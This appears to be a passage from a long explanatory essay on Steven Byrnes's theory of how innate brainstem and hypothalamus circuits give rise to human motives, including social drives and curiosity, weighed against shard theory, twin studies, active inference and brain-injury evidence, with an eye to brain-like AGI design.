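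One of several readers who objected in the comments suggested that the genome could pick out a concept by example. It might encode a few crude pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect a reaction to whichever neuron responded to them most. It could similarly identify death as whatever concept best fits something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to act. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replied that ideas of death vary too much between cultures, and that children often have to learn that a dead person hasn't simply gone away. The reader answered that a rough match would be enough, since people who believe in ghosts still avoid lions. That is a fair answer, but "what follows serious illness" is itself a learned idea that the genome would have to find first, unlike pictures of trees, which can come in through the eyes.

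Cannell proposed that a simple innate detector could guide the learning of a more complex concept, and called this proxy matching. His main example was imprinting in chicks. A crude detector for large things moving nearby nearly always picks out a chick's parents, so the chick learns what they look like and follows them. The detector can also pick out a human or a glider. Turner objected that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so it doesn't show that the genome can locate a hidden concept. He was right about that, but evolution may only have had to produce a crude detector that starts the right kind of learning.

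Another reader pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating their bodies long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learned partly by predicting signals from inside the body, so their concepts were connected to the older circuits from the start. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that this mechanism worked for abstract concepts.

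Another suggestion was that concepts might form at predictable distances from one another, so that the genome could locate one from the positions of others. Turner replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas, yet still care about other people. This reply is weaker than he thought, because the scans of blind volunteers touching faces showed that at least one such area forms in its usual place without sight. But even if everyone's concepts of people form in the same small area, a fixed circuit would still have to find the right neurons within it, and these surely differ from person to person.

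Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. These numbers depend heavily on what counts as access, and much of the dispute was about the word "directly". Turner never denied that genes influence what people care about. He argued that they are unlikely to do so by wiring in a reaction to a particular abstract concept, but his argument allows for a circuit that learns where the concept is.

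### Thought assessors

Byrnes's thought assessors are circuits of this kind. Each one learns to predict a single innate reaction from whatever the cortex is currently representing. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains them with the tension people feel near a large spider:

1. A detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering movement and triggers the tension.
2. Meanwhile, the assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons. Some of them represent the spider and some the room, but nothing labels them as such.
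3. The tension itself serves as the teaching signal, which tells the assessor what it should have predicted.
4. If the assessor predicted too little tension, its connections from the active neurons strengthen. If it predicted too much, they weaken.
5. Later, the thought of a spider activates the assessor when there is no spider in view, and the assessor's output can trigger the tension.

The learning rule can have the same form as the one for granule cells:

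p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of input i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, p is the prediction, s is the reaction that actually occurs, and η is again the speed of learning.

Suppose η is 0.5, both connections start at zero, and someone meets a spider in a cellar. The inputs for *spider* and *cellar* are both active and the reaction is 1, so both connections rise to 0.5. On the next visit to the cellar there is no spider and no reaction. The assessor predicts 0.5, which is too high, so the cellar's connection falls to 0.25. Then a spider appears in the garden, and the spider's connection rises to 0.75. The assessor has begun to distinguish the spider from the cellar, without any innate information about which neurons stood for spiders and which for cellars.

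If somebody says there is a spider behind you, your brainstem gets no image of it. Byrnes thinks the innate circuit can instead use the assessor's prediction to produce the reaction. Then s equals p, so there is no error and nothing changes, and the fear doesn't fade just because the spider is out of sight. But the circuit must sometimes override the assessor, or a mistaken fear would last forever.

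Ordinary learned value could not do this job by itself. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) describes a hypothetical person for whom only the sight of a spider is innately bad. They could stop the punishment by closing their eyes. They might stay nervous for a while because the two situations are similar, but they would soon learn that an unseen spider does no harm. An assessor prevents this because it acts before the brain calculates the reward, so the thought of a nearby spider is itself punishing. This also explains how a thought can be rewarding, as when someone realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment.

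The assessor sends the innate circuit only a prediction of a reaction that the circuit can already produce, not a description of a spider. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or even thousands of assessors. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, while others predict crying, goosebumps or running from a predator. The innate circuits therefore receive much more information than a single reward prediction error could carry.

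The assessor could also learn the wrong thing. If you are daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs across the floor, the active neurons mostly represent the singer. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem solves this by forcing attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream before much learning happens. He also thinks these connections hardly change while a person is only imagining or remembering something. He guesses that the assessors are small groups of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum (a region connected with the hypothalamus) and part of the nucleus accumbens. Some may also be in the cortex.

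### From tickling to jokes

Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play, like the bow a dog makes before a mock fight. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing with each other, and need a way to show that they don't mean it. According to Asterisk, Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe. Tickling a baby meets both conditions, because something is grabbing at its body while it is safe in a parent's arms. Marblestone says researchers have found these circuits in experiments with tickled rats.

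As a child grows, an assessor could learn which situations usually lead to laughter. A parent's playful expression might be enough to trigger laughter after it has come before tickling many times. But this learning can't fully explain why a child laughs at jokes, because a joke about a tax inspector has almost nothing in common with being tickled. The assessors for danger and safety would also have to be involved. If the child has learned to find an angry official slightly threatening, and can tell that this one is only in a story, both conditions for laughter are present even though the situation is new. The child's laughter can then train the assessor that predicts it.

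This account explains quite well why people laugh nervously and why the same insult is funny from a friend but not from a stranger. It explains much less about why one joke works and another on the same subject doesn't. The rat experiments support only its starting point, since they can't show how a learned idea comes to activate the circuit.

### Flies, songbirds and infants

Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body. Marblestone takes this as a sign that brains have trained many separate assessors since early in evolution. Flies also have a simple version of the symbol grounding problem, which strengthens the comparison. The mushroom body's wiring differs between individuals, so the genome can't specify which of its cells will respond to a particular smell. Separate teaching signals would let each compartment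 learn what that smell predicts. This makes the general design plausible, but it doesn't show that mammals use it for thoughts about other individuals.

In songbirds, the reward depends on something learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs its current song rather than correcting it.

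No gene contains the tutor's song, so an innate wish to copy it must use a memory of the song. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's, then uses this to train its singing. This is a looser use of the term, because an assessor learns by predicting an innate reaction, and it isn't clear which reaction would teach the bird what a good match is. The bird may instead have a specialised circuit for comparing sounds. The experiments show that the brain can calculate rewards from learned content, as Byrnes's theory requires, but they don't show that it does so in the way he describes.

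The other supporting case is a computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze, from Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012). The model starts with an innate detector for "mover" events, in which one object causes another to move. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector can label examples from which the model learns what hands look like. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes. Because people tend to look towards their hands when they use them, the model can then use the position of the hand to learn which way the eyes are pointing.

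Following an adult's gaze then helps a child attend to the same things, which helps the child imitate others and understand what they know. The model shows that a crude detector can be enough to start a chain of increasingly abstract learning, much as Cannell proposed. It doesn't show that infants learn this way, and it explains how they could acquire a concept but not why they would care about it.

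### Detecting another person's feelings

Nearly all animals treat members of their own species (conspecifics) differently from everything else, whether by mating with them, fighting them or looking after them. From this, Byrnes infers that animals have innate detectors for conspecifics. In humans, these would respond to things like faces, voices and the way people walk. He proposes that the detectors all switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. An assessor learns to predict this signal, so the signal also switches on when you think about a friend who isn't there.

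The flag indicates only that you are thinking about a person. For you to care how that person feels, the innate circuits also need some information about the person's feelings. Byrnes suggests they get it by briefly reusing what your brain has learned about your own feelings.

Suppose your boss, Zoe, walks in looking tense. Your attention turns to her, and for a fraction of a second the flag stops you from attending to signals from your own body. The parts of your cortex that normally represent how you feel now settle on whatever best fits the rest of your thoughts. Those thoughts are about Zoe, so these parts represent tension. An assessor that has learned from your own experience to recognise tension responds to this pattern. Because the flag is on, the innate circuits treat the assessor's response as information about Zoe.

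You may also feel tense yourself, because Zoe enjoys ordering you about. In Byrnes's account, this tension comes from a different assessor for the same reaction. That assessor receives visual information and has learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful for you, even when she is calm.

The assessor that detects Zoe's feelings has to stop learning while it does so. Otherwise it would predict tension when your own body wasn't tense, and the mismatch would count as an error. In the equation above, s would be 0 while p was positive, so the connections would weaken every time. After enough meetings, you would no longer register how other people felt.

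Byrnes emphasizes that this is much less than empathy in the usual sense. It may be only a learned association between Zoe and the idea of stress, and you needn't share the feeling or imagine her point of view. It also works only for feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your hypothalamus can't use the information, because it has no innate response to saxophones.

### How sympathy and approval follow

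The innate circuits now have an estimate of whether the other person is pleased or displeased. Byrnes thinks they turn it into a reward using two further signals. One represents whether the person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other is arousal, a brief surge of alertness that reflects how much is at stake. He gives no equation, but the simplest version would be

r = a × f × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems (negative if they are displeased), f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal.

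If your neighbour and your boss seem equally pleased (p = 2) and equally friendly (f = 0.5), but your boss causes three times as much arousal, the reward is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss. With an enemy, f is negative, so their pleasure is unpleasant to you and their suffering is rewarding. The friend signal depends partly on experience. For example, someone who feeds you when you are hungry will come to seem more like a friend.

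*Social drives 1* divides the rewards from this circuit into four types, depending on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes being thought well of by a friend, or someone you look up to, pleasant. Byrnes once thought that the wish for approval needed its own innate drive, because the brain would have to detect that another person's pleasure was about you in particular.

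He now thinks it follows from when the circuit is most active. Eye contact and someone walking up and saying "hey" both strongly activate the detectors for other people. At these moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So the rewards tend to come when someone is pleased with you, and you learn to want that, even though the innate circuit responds only to their pleasure.

Marblestone's shame might work in the same way. When Marblestone makes the mistake, the admired scientist looks up, which switches on the flag and causes a lot of arousal. Marblestone sees the scientist as a friend, so their apparent displeasure produces a strong punishment. Assessors can produce a weaker version when he imagines the scene again that evening. None of these innate circuits needs a concept of science or reputation. This explanation would also fit the patient who felt shame during stimulation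 of the hypothalamus.

Compassion and a craving for approval don't seem to go together that closely, which is surprising if one circuit produces both drives. Byrnes explains this through differences in arousal. Someone who barely reacts to a person across the room, but does react to eye contact, will mostly get rewards when others are thinking about them, so they should end up caring more about approval than about other people's welfare. He predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to be like this, but he hasn't checked.

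Approval also seems to explain well why people follow the norms of those they admire, but it is less clear how it explains why they punish others for breaking them. One reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, and others learn to read that anger as a sign of what someone values. Anger can win approval only after that. This is plausible, but the explanation now relies on a second process that he admits he hasn't worked out in detail.

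### Tested parts and conjecture

Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the assessors as very well established. He feels "pretty good" about the idea that the brain reads other people's feelings by shifting attention, but considers the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified.

The evidence for the assessors is weaker than this ranking suggests. Experiments on innate detectors, dopamine and the amygdala are evidence for the parts an assessor would need. But it is still an inference that the brain has hundreds of assessors, each trained by its own innate reaction and able to trigger that reaction.

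There is hardly any direct evidence for the social circuits. Nobody has identified the cells that would encode the flag or the distinction between friend and enemy. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found their isolation and reunion neurons, but he attributes loneliness to a separate circuit.

Rats sometimes help each other in flexible ways. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues in which rats helped others by choosing one arm of a maze. It also cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. The theory would predict that dependence on friendship. But Byrnes acknowledges that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require reading the other rat's feelings. He also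 found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to make a disliked rat suffer.

One way to test the theory would be to find the innate face detector, trace the cells it connects to, and study each group in turn. A group that became active at the sight, sound and smell of other animals would be a good candidate for the flag. It should also respond when an animal merely expects company, which would be harder to test. Byrnes hopes that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain will speed up the search. Marblestone thinks a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years.

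The theory has also changed quickly. Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it, but he now thinks this desire depends on how important the interaction feels. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. The paper on the newer account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), reached its third version in May 2026 and still describes itself as a sketch.

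### Shard theory

Pope and Turner developed a related account, *shard theory*, in 2022. They proposed that a person's values are a large collection of habits of thought, or shards, each of which becomes active in certain contexts and then influences what the person does. A few crude innate rewards build up these shards through experience. A child who gets sweet juice at his grandmother's house, for example, might develop one shard that favours reaching for nearby juice and another that favours visiting her. Pope and Turner think most shards pursue goals only in the limited sense that a thermostat does.

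The theory could explain why people don't simply try to maximise reward. Most people can understand that an electrode in the right part of the brain might give them enormous pleasure, but few want one. If reward merely strengthened the thoughts that came before it, people would have grown up caring about friends, food and work rather than reward itself, and none of the resulting shards would favour the electrode. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many people do become addicted to drugs, so the theory also has to explain why this protection fails in those cases.

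Turner says he knows of no disagreement with Byrnes about neuroscience, and shard theory borrows heavily from Byrnes's picture of the brain. They differ more in emphasis. Byrnes doubts that the innate rewards are crude. He estimates that describing them would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. He also prefers to call an adult's learned likes "desires". Genes may well affect the sense of beauty that makes a particular river appealing, even though nobody has a gene for liking that river.

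Byrnes seems closer to the truth on this point, since the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many different cell types and drive circuits. This is compatible with most of shard theory, because a complicated set of drives could still produce values that depend on context.

### The heritability of values

Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, also argued in 2022 that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He pointed to studies of twins and adopted children, which find that differences in political, religious and moral values are partly genetic. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually little effect from growing up in the same family. If genes supply only a few crude rewards, which Miller took to be much the same in everyone, it is hard to see why differences in abstract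 values would be partly genetic.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

V_G is the variation due to genes and V_E the variation due to everything else, assuming the two add up. If both are 1, heritability is 0.5. If people's circumstances become more alike and V_E falls to 0.25, heritability rises to 0.8, although nobody's genes have changed.

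We can learn little from a trait's heritability about how genes produce it. Genes give people two feet, but the number of feet has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one or both through accidents or illness. Playing basketball is probably quite heritable, but mainly because tall people are more likely to play. Most twin studies compare people within a single culture, so they can't show that culture has little effect on values.

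Pope replied that shard theory never required everyone to have the same innate rewards. Foxes became tame after breeders repeatedly selected the friendliest, which suggests that their drives already varied genetically. Genes might also affect how quickly someone learns or what holds their attention. A person who reacts more strongly to other people's disapproval could easily end up with different politics, without any gene that refers to politics.

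Miller added that some traits become more heritable with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, genetic influence should shrink over time. But a reward function shapes what someone learns throughout life. Byrnes gives the example of a child whose drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who has never come across any. By adulthood, that person will have met many more ideas and had time to settle on those that suit them. Similarly, artificial learners start out behaving randomly and come to reflect their reward function only through training.

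Miller also thought Turner had misunderstood evolution. He wrote that the genome never has to search an adult brain for the concept of death, because genes that happen to build a more cautious animal will spread. He is right that evolution can favour caution even if nobody can say how the genes produce it. But Turner was asking what those genes do as the brain develops, and natural selection doesn't explain that.

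Heritability is therefore poor evidence against either shard theory or thought assessors. One reader suggested a better test: looking for a gene whose only observable effect is to change how people think about something abstract, such as seeking power. Such a gene would be hard to explain through drive strengths or learning settings, which ought to affect many values at once. But the genetic findings that Miller himself describes are evidence against such a gene, because most traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and a typical variant influences many traits.

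## Can a learner generate motives of its own?

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 6: Big picture of motivation*, which Byrnes partly rewrote in June 2026, contains the strongest form of the claim about innate motives. In his example, someone is on a hunger strike for freedom, and both the wish to eat and the wish for freedom come ultimately from innate drives that conflict.

Byrnes's main argument is a regress. If you ask why the hunger striker cares about freedom, and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, the answer will probably be something else that freedom leads to. You can then ask why that matters, and so on. Eventually something has to feel good or bad with no further reason, and he concludes that this feeling must come from an innate drive.

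The last step does not follow from the regress, which shows only that some wants have no further reason behind them. A person might have learned to want something for its own sake. Whether that would count against Byrnes depends on what "comes from" means.

### History, present cause and content

An innate drive could be the *historical cause* of the hunger striker's wish for political freedom, if rewards such as other people's approval once taught her to value freedom. It could be the *present cause*, if she would stop caring about freedom as soon as the drive stopped. Or it could supply the *content*, what the wish is about. No innate drive is about political freedom, and Byrnes doesn't suggest that one is.

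Experiments on rats show that a cue can keep the value it got from a reward after the reward itself becomes unpleasant. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes one that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Afterwards, the rats pressed a lever even though it produced only the cue.

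In an earlier experiment, animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but still responded to the tone. This suggests that a learned value may depend less on the original reward when more steps separate the two. However, the experiment measured conditioned responses such as salivation, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work for the tone.

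Learned values also tend to fade when the innate reward stops, at least in that setting, so drives may help maintain some values as well as create them.

Byrnes's own theory allows the present causes of a motive to be learned, since innate circuits often use a thought assessor's prediction unchanged. When a reader asked whether all the information steering a person's thinking at such times comes from the learning system, Byrnes answered that it basically does, within the limits of a simplified model. His claim must therefore be mostly about how motives originated.

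### Curiosity

A kitten will furiously chase a piece of string that it can't eat. AI researchers produce something similar by calculating part of a program's reward from its own predictions. In the simplest version, the reward is the size of the prediction error e, so the program seeks out whatever surprises it. Another version rewards progress:

r = e(before) − e(after)

Suppose a program watches a screen of random static, and its prediction error stays at 10 however long it looks. If it is rewarded for error, it gets 10 every time and may never look away. If it is rewarded for progress, meaning a reduction in error, it gets 10 − 10 = 0. With a toy whose movements it gradually learns to predict, its error might fall from 10 to 6, 3 and 2. The rewards for progress would then be 4, 3 and 1, dropping to zero once the error stops falling.

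Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that such signals often help artificial agents learn faster. Researchers have also tried rewarding agents for controlling their surroundings or for taking actions with predictable results. Most of this work added the signals to an ordinary reward function rather than replacing it.

Curiosity is a test case for the claim that a learner without content has no aims. If programmers gave the zero-reward version of MuZero a reward for progress, it would begin to explore and would have a motive before it had learned anything about the world.

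One reader asked Byrnes whether human curiosity might similarly arise from how the cortex and neighbouring regions are organised, without a drive in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes first distinguished learning from motivation. The cortex changes its connections to correct its predictions, but a *wish* to reduce prediction errors would have to affect what people choose to do. He wasn't sure that people have such a wish. They seek novelty, and they don't spend all day in a dark room, where their predictions would rarely be wrong. On the other hand, they sometimes dislike being confused.

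Byrnes accepted that signals from the cortex and related areas contribute to the reward calculation. Some circuit then has to determine their effect. When a connection runs from the cortex to the brainstem, he said, the choice of which end to credit is a little arbitrary, although in the examples he had seen it made more sense to credit the brainstem or hypothalamus.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (2013) instead hypothesises that the value of novelty originates in the hippocampus, while the value of things like food comes mainly from the amygdala. This is reasonable, because the brain can't recognise something as new without a record of what is familiar. If so, part of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem would supply the signal for novelty.

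To find new things worth approaching, the brain needs a rule that gives novelty a positive value, as well as a signal that something is new. That rule is probably innate, wherever it is located. As Rigoli points out, very young children often seek novelty and surprise when they gain nothing else by it. They have had little time to learn that exploring is useful. Some of adults' curiosity may be a learned strategy, since they have had plenty of time to learn this.

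Curiosity could therefore show that some first motives start outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it still has an innate source. It also explains little about what people come to care about. Byrnes imagines a purely curious machine that finds deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people.

### Goals that someone else chooses

People can start to pursue an outcome just because an experimenter has called it a goal. McDougle and colleagues reported in 2022 that people can do this with abstract outcomes with no value of their own, and that the brain's reward circuits help them learn from the results.

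Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, measured how well this works. Participants saw six pictures, one at a time and 12 times each, and had to discover which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In other blocks, the screen first showed two abstract patterns, labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer made the goal pattern appear.

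The 54 participants in the first experiment learned from the patterns, but not as well as from points, even when the same pair appeared throughout a block. Learning got steadily worse as the number of pairs in a block rose from one to four, but participants were no worse at recognising the goal pattern when it appeared. Molinaro and Collins think that keeping track of the goals takes up working memory, leaving less for learning the keys. With practice, people may reduce the goals to a simple rule, such as "all the goal images are purple", which takes much less effort to apply.

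A second experiment, with 51 participants, tested this idea with eight geometric figures per block. In some blocks a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and fill together. Both kinds of block had the same number of goal images, but participants learned the keys better and recognised the goals more accurately when one feature was enough. People with a larger difference in recognition did not noticeably have a larger difference in learning.

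Molinaro and Collins conclude that people have a third class of reward besides innate rewards and those learned by association. Its value comes from whatever the person is currently trying to do.

Brain scans fit this view fairly well. In most experiments on choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Both choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the task than on how rewarding it was. But the researchers also found separate signals for expected reward, so the task had not replaced ordinary values.

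Juechems and Summerfield offer a more general theory. They take the idea that reducing a deficit such as hunger or thirst is rewarding, and extend it to learned targets such as financial security or professional status. In their theory, a student who decides to become a lawyer would find it rewarding to get closer to that goal, and wouldn't have to compare the rewards of every possible career.

They support the theory with an experiment in which people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The zoo's earnings depended on whichever animal was scarcer. With two lions and six elephants, for example, it earned 2 units. Two more lions would have doubled the earnings, but two more elephants would have added nothing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, reflected how much a choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total number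 of animals. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, further up and back, reflected how uneven the numbers were.

One would expect these signals if the brain measures progress towards a learned target. But the animals were worth money in the end, a limitation that Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge.

Rigoli raises a more general problem with instructed goals. Someone who follows a psychologist's instructions may not value the outcome at all, and may just want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. If Byrnes's Approval Reward exists, it could easily make an abstract pattern worth pursuing for an hour.

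*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly and colleagues, 2014) suggests how drives and adopted goals could both matter. While people are choosing a goal, they weigh its costs and benefits carefully. Once they commit to it, they mainly value progress towards it. Innate drives might therefore influence which goals a person adopts but have much less effect on the steps that follow.

The experiments are good evidence that people can adopt a temporary reward function within seconds, without the repeated pairings that gave the rats' cue its value, but they do little to show that people do so for no prior reason. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know where long-term goals come from. They can't say that people choose goals for their rewards, because in their theory the rewards depend on the goals. They suggest that basic needs may lead to simple goals and those to more complex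 ones, that friends and advertising play a part, and that the process is probably somewhat arbitrary. If the chain does begin with bodily needs, Byrnes's historical claim still holds.

### Preferences as expectations

In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, reward isn't a separate quantity. The agent has a model that gives each possible observation a probability, and it acts to avoid the improbable ones. To prefer something is to expect it strongly. The cost of an observation o is its surprise:

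−ln P(o)

Suppose a man's model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.9 and a dangerously low one a probability of 0.1. Surprise, the negative natural log of the probability, is then about 0.11 for being warm and 2.30 for being cold, so he goes indoors. In the full theory, he also favours actions that reduce uncertainty, so the theory can include curiosity.

This part of the theory is easy to translate back into the language of reward. If r(o) = ln P(o), then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected reward. The translation also works in the other direction. With a finite number of outcomes, any reward function can be turned into probabilities by setting

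P(o) = e^r(o) / Σ e^r

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The absence of a reward function is therefore largely a matter of bookkeeping, and the question about its origin becomes a question about the origin of P.

P can't come entirely from experience. A man who had been cold every day for a year would learn to expect the cold, and by the formula he would come to prefer it. To avoid this, the theory has to keep some expectations fixed whatever happens, and evolution is their obvious source. These fixed expectations also explain why such an agent wouldn't stay in a dark room. It would get hungry there, and hunger would violate an innate expectation of being fed.

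Active inference may still differ from Byrnes's account on where the first preferences are. If the fixed expectations belong to the cortex's model of the world, the cortex starts with useful content and doesn't learn from scratch. But the hypothalamus could hold them instead, since any circuit that regulates body temperature needs a reference value to compare it with. In that case the two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary.

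### Vows and ideals

Some people keep a vow of celibacy even though evolution favors a strong sex drive. Other drives may outweigh it, so their celibacy doesn't necessarily show that reason can overcome instinct. When a reader brought up a captured revolutionary who would rather be tortured to death than reveal a secret, Byrnes answered that the wish to be liked and admired competes with the pain. A monk may likewise gain the respect of people he looks up to by staying celibate.

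It is harder to explain why such contests are so one-sided. A hunger striker might ask friends to keep food away from her, but hunger seldom leads people to plan how to break their own resolutions. If both desires began with simple innate circuits, it is odd that only one benefits from foresight. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes suggests that people can't plan to bind themselves without thinking about themselves, which makes them think about how they look to others. Those thoughts produce pride and other social feelings, so social drives have an advantage in the planning that a vow requires.

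This explanation works well for public vows, but some people keep private ones for years. Byrnes can reply that an imagined audience also triggers the innate reactions. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation very difficult to test, because almost any commitment can be traced to the approval of imagined people.

Rigoli suggests how an ideal might grow out of more concrete rewards. Suppose a boy's community approves when he attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and obeys his parents. His brain may identify "respecting tradition" as what these have in common, and come to value it even in situations where nobody has ever rewarded him. The drive for approval would help produce this ideal, but the community would supply its content. Rigoli describes the idea as speculative, but it fits with evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values before adulthood and largely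 keep them.

In the same paper, Rigoli makes the more radical proposal that people can acquire an end just by watching someone else pursue it. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had seen an adult attack a doll were later more likely to attack it themselves, although nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli thinks the children may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted the same aim.

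A simpler explanation is that the children might have copied the adult's movements or hoped to bond with the adult, although Rigoli notes that they did it later, in a non-social setting. Studies of "goal contagion" don't settle the question. In one, reading about a person trying to make money led people to pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. The story apparently activated an existing goal rather than creating a new one.

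Byrnes thinks people copy others because they want to, so imitation depends on innate drives. But if Rigoli is right, imitation can lead a person to value something new for its own sake without any reward, innate or learned. The tendency to imitate would be innate, but it wouldn't be a drive. This would be the most serious of the challenges to Byrnes if it were correct, but it has little direct evidence so far.

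### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

Studying brain injuries is another way to investigate whether the cortex stores moral motives or creates them. Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (2021) and concluded that earlier damage generally impairs moral thinking more than later damage.

Anderson and colleagues (1999) describe two striking cases. One was a girl who was run over by a car at 15 months, and the other was a boy who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. Both seemed to recover well. But from the age of three the girl hardly responded to punishment, and as a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people. The boy grew into a man who threatened others, ran up large debts and neglected his child. Neither showed guilt. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-behaved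 siblings.

On a standard test of moral reasoning, the patients whose brains were damaged in childhood reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. People who suffer similar damage as adults also make poor decisions, but they rarely steal or become violent. They still know the moral rules and can solve hypothetical social problems.

This part of the cortex seems to matter more for acquiring moral motives than for keeping them. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) compared eight people injured there before the age of 17 with six injured as adults. Those injured early were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules for selfish reasons, while those injured as adults rejected this about as often as healthy people do. This suggests that the region isn't the only store of moral motives, because damage in adulthood would then remove them as thoroughly as early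 damage.

One of Anderson and colleagues' tests gives a clue to what the region contributes. A sudden loud noise made both patients' skin sweat normally. But in a gambling game, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they make a risky choice, and these patients never did. They still had an innate reaction but lacked the learned anticipation of a bad outcome. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (2011) similarly suggests that the region helps to connect situations with their emotional tone, and that someone injured later in life can draw on connections they made before the injury.

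This agrees with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns to connect its concepts with innate reactions. But if the cortex created moral motives by itself, early damage to it would also prevent them. A normal reaction to noise is also weak evidence of whether the patients' innate social drives were intact, and there were only two patients.

The same cases weaken one of Byrnes's arguments. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but don't care, and he attributes this to unusual innate drives. They are a good example of moral knowledge without moral motivation, but Anderson and colleagues' patients behaved much like psychopaths after damage to the cortex, so a lack of moral motivation doesn't by itself show that someone's drives are unusual.

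### Could the claim be false?

The broadest form of the claim, that every human motive goes back to something innate, is close to true by definition for a learner that starts without content. Such a learner begins with only its innate rules and whatever reaches its senses. If sensory information can't make anything good or bad, as Byrnes argues from Hume's law, something innate has to. Curiosity, a tendency to imitate and fixed expectations would all support the claim, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would not support it.

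The narrower claim is that every motive got its value, at some point in the person's life, from reward circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This could be false, but it has good support for hunger, thirst and the learned wants that develop from them, because experimenters can switch on the circuits and watch the animal's behaviour change. For ideals, it is mostly an extrapolation. The claim that every motive still depends on these circuits for its value is false if the rats' cue is typical of learned values.

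Rigoli describes a design that could test the narrower claim. One animal watches another press a lever to produce a neutral visual cue. The observer can then produce the same cue by pulling a chain, so copying the other animal's movements won't produce it. Experimenters could also silence the observer's innate social circuits while it watches. If the observer still pulled the chain to produce the cue, it would have acquired a desire that no known drive had rewarded. If it ignored the cue, that would support Byrnes's view only modestly, because humans learn from one another far more than other animals do.

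## What the designer of a brain-like AGI would have to specify

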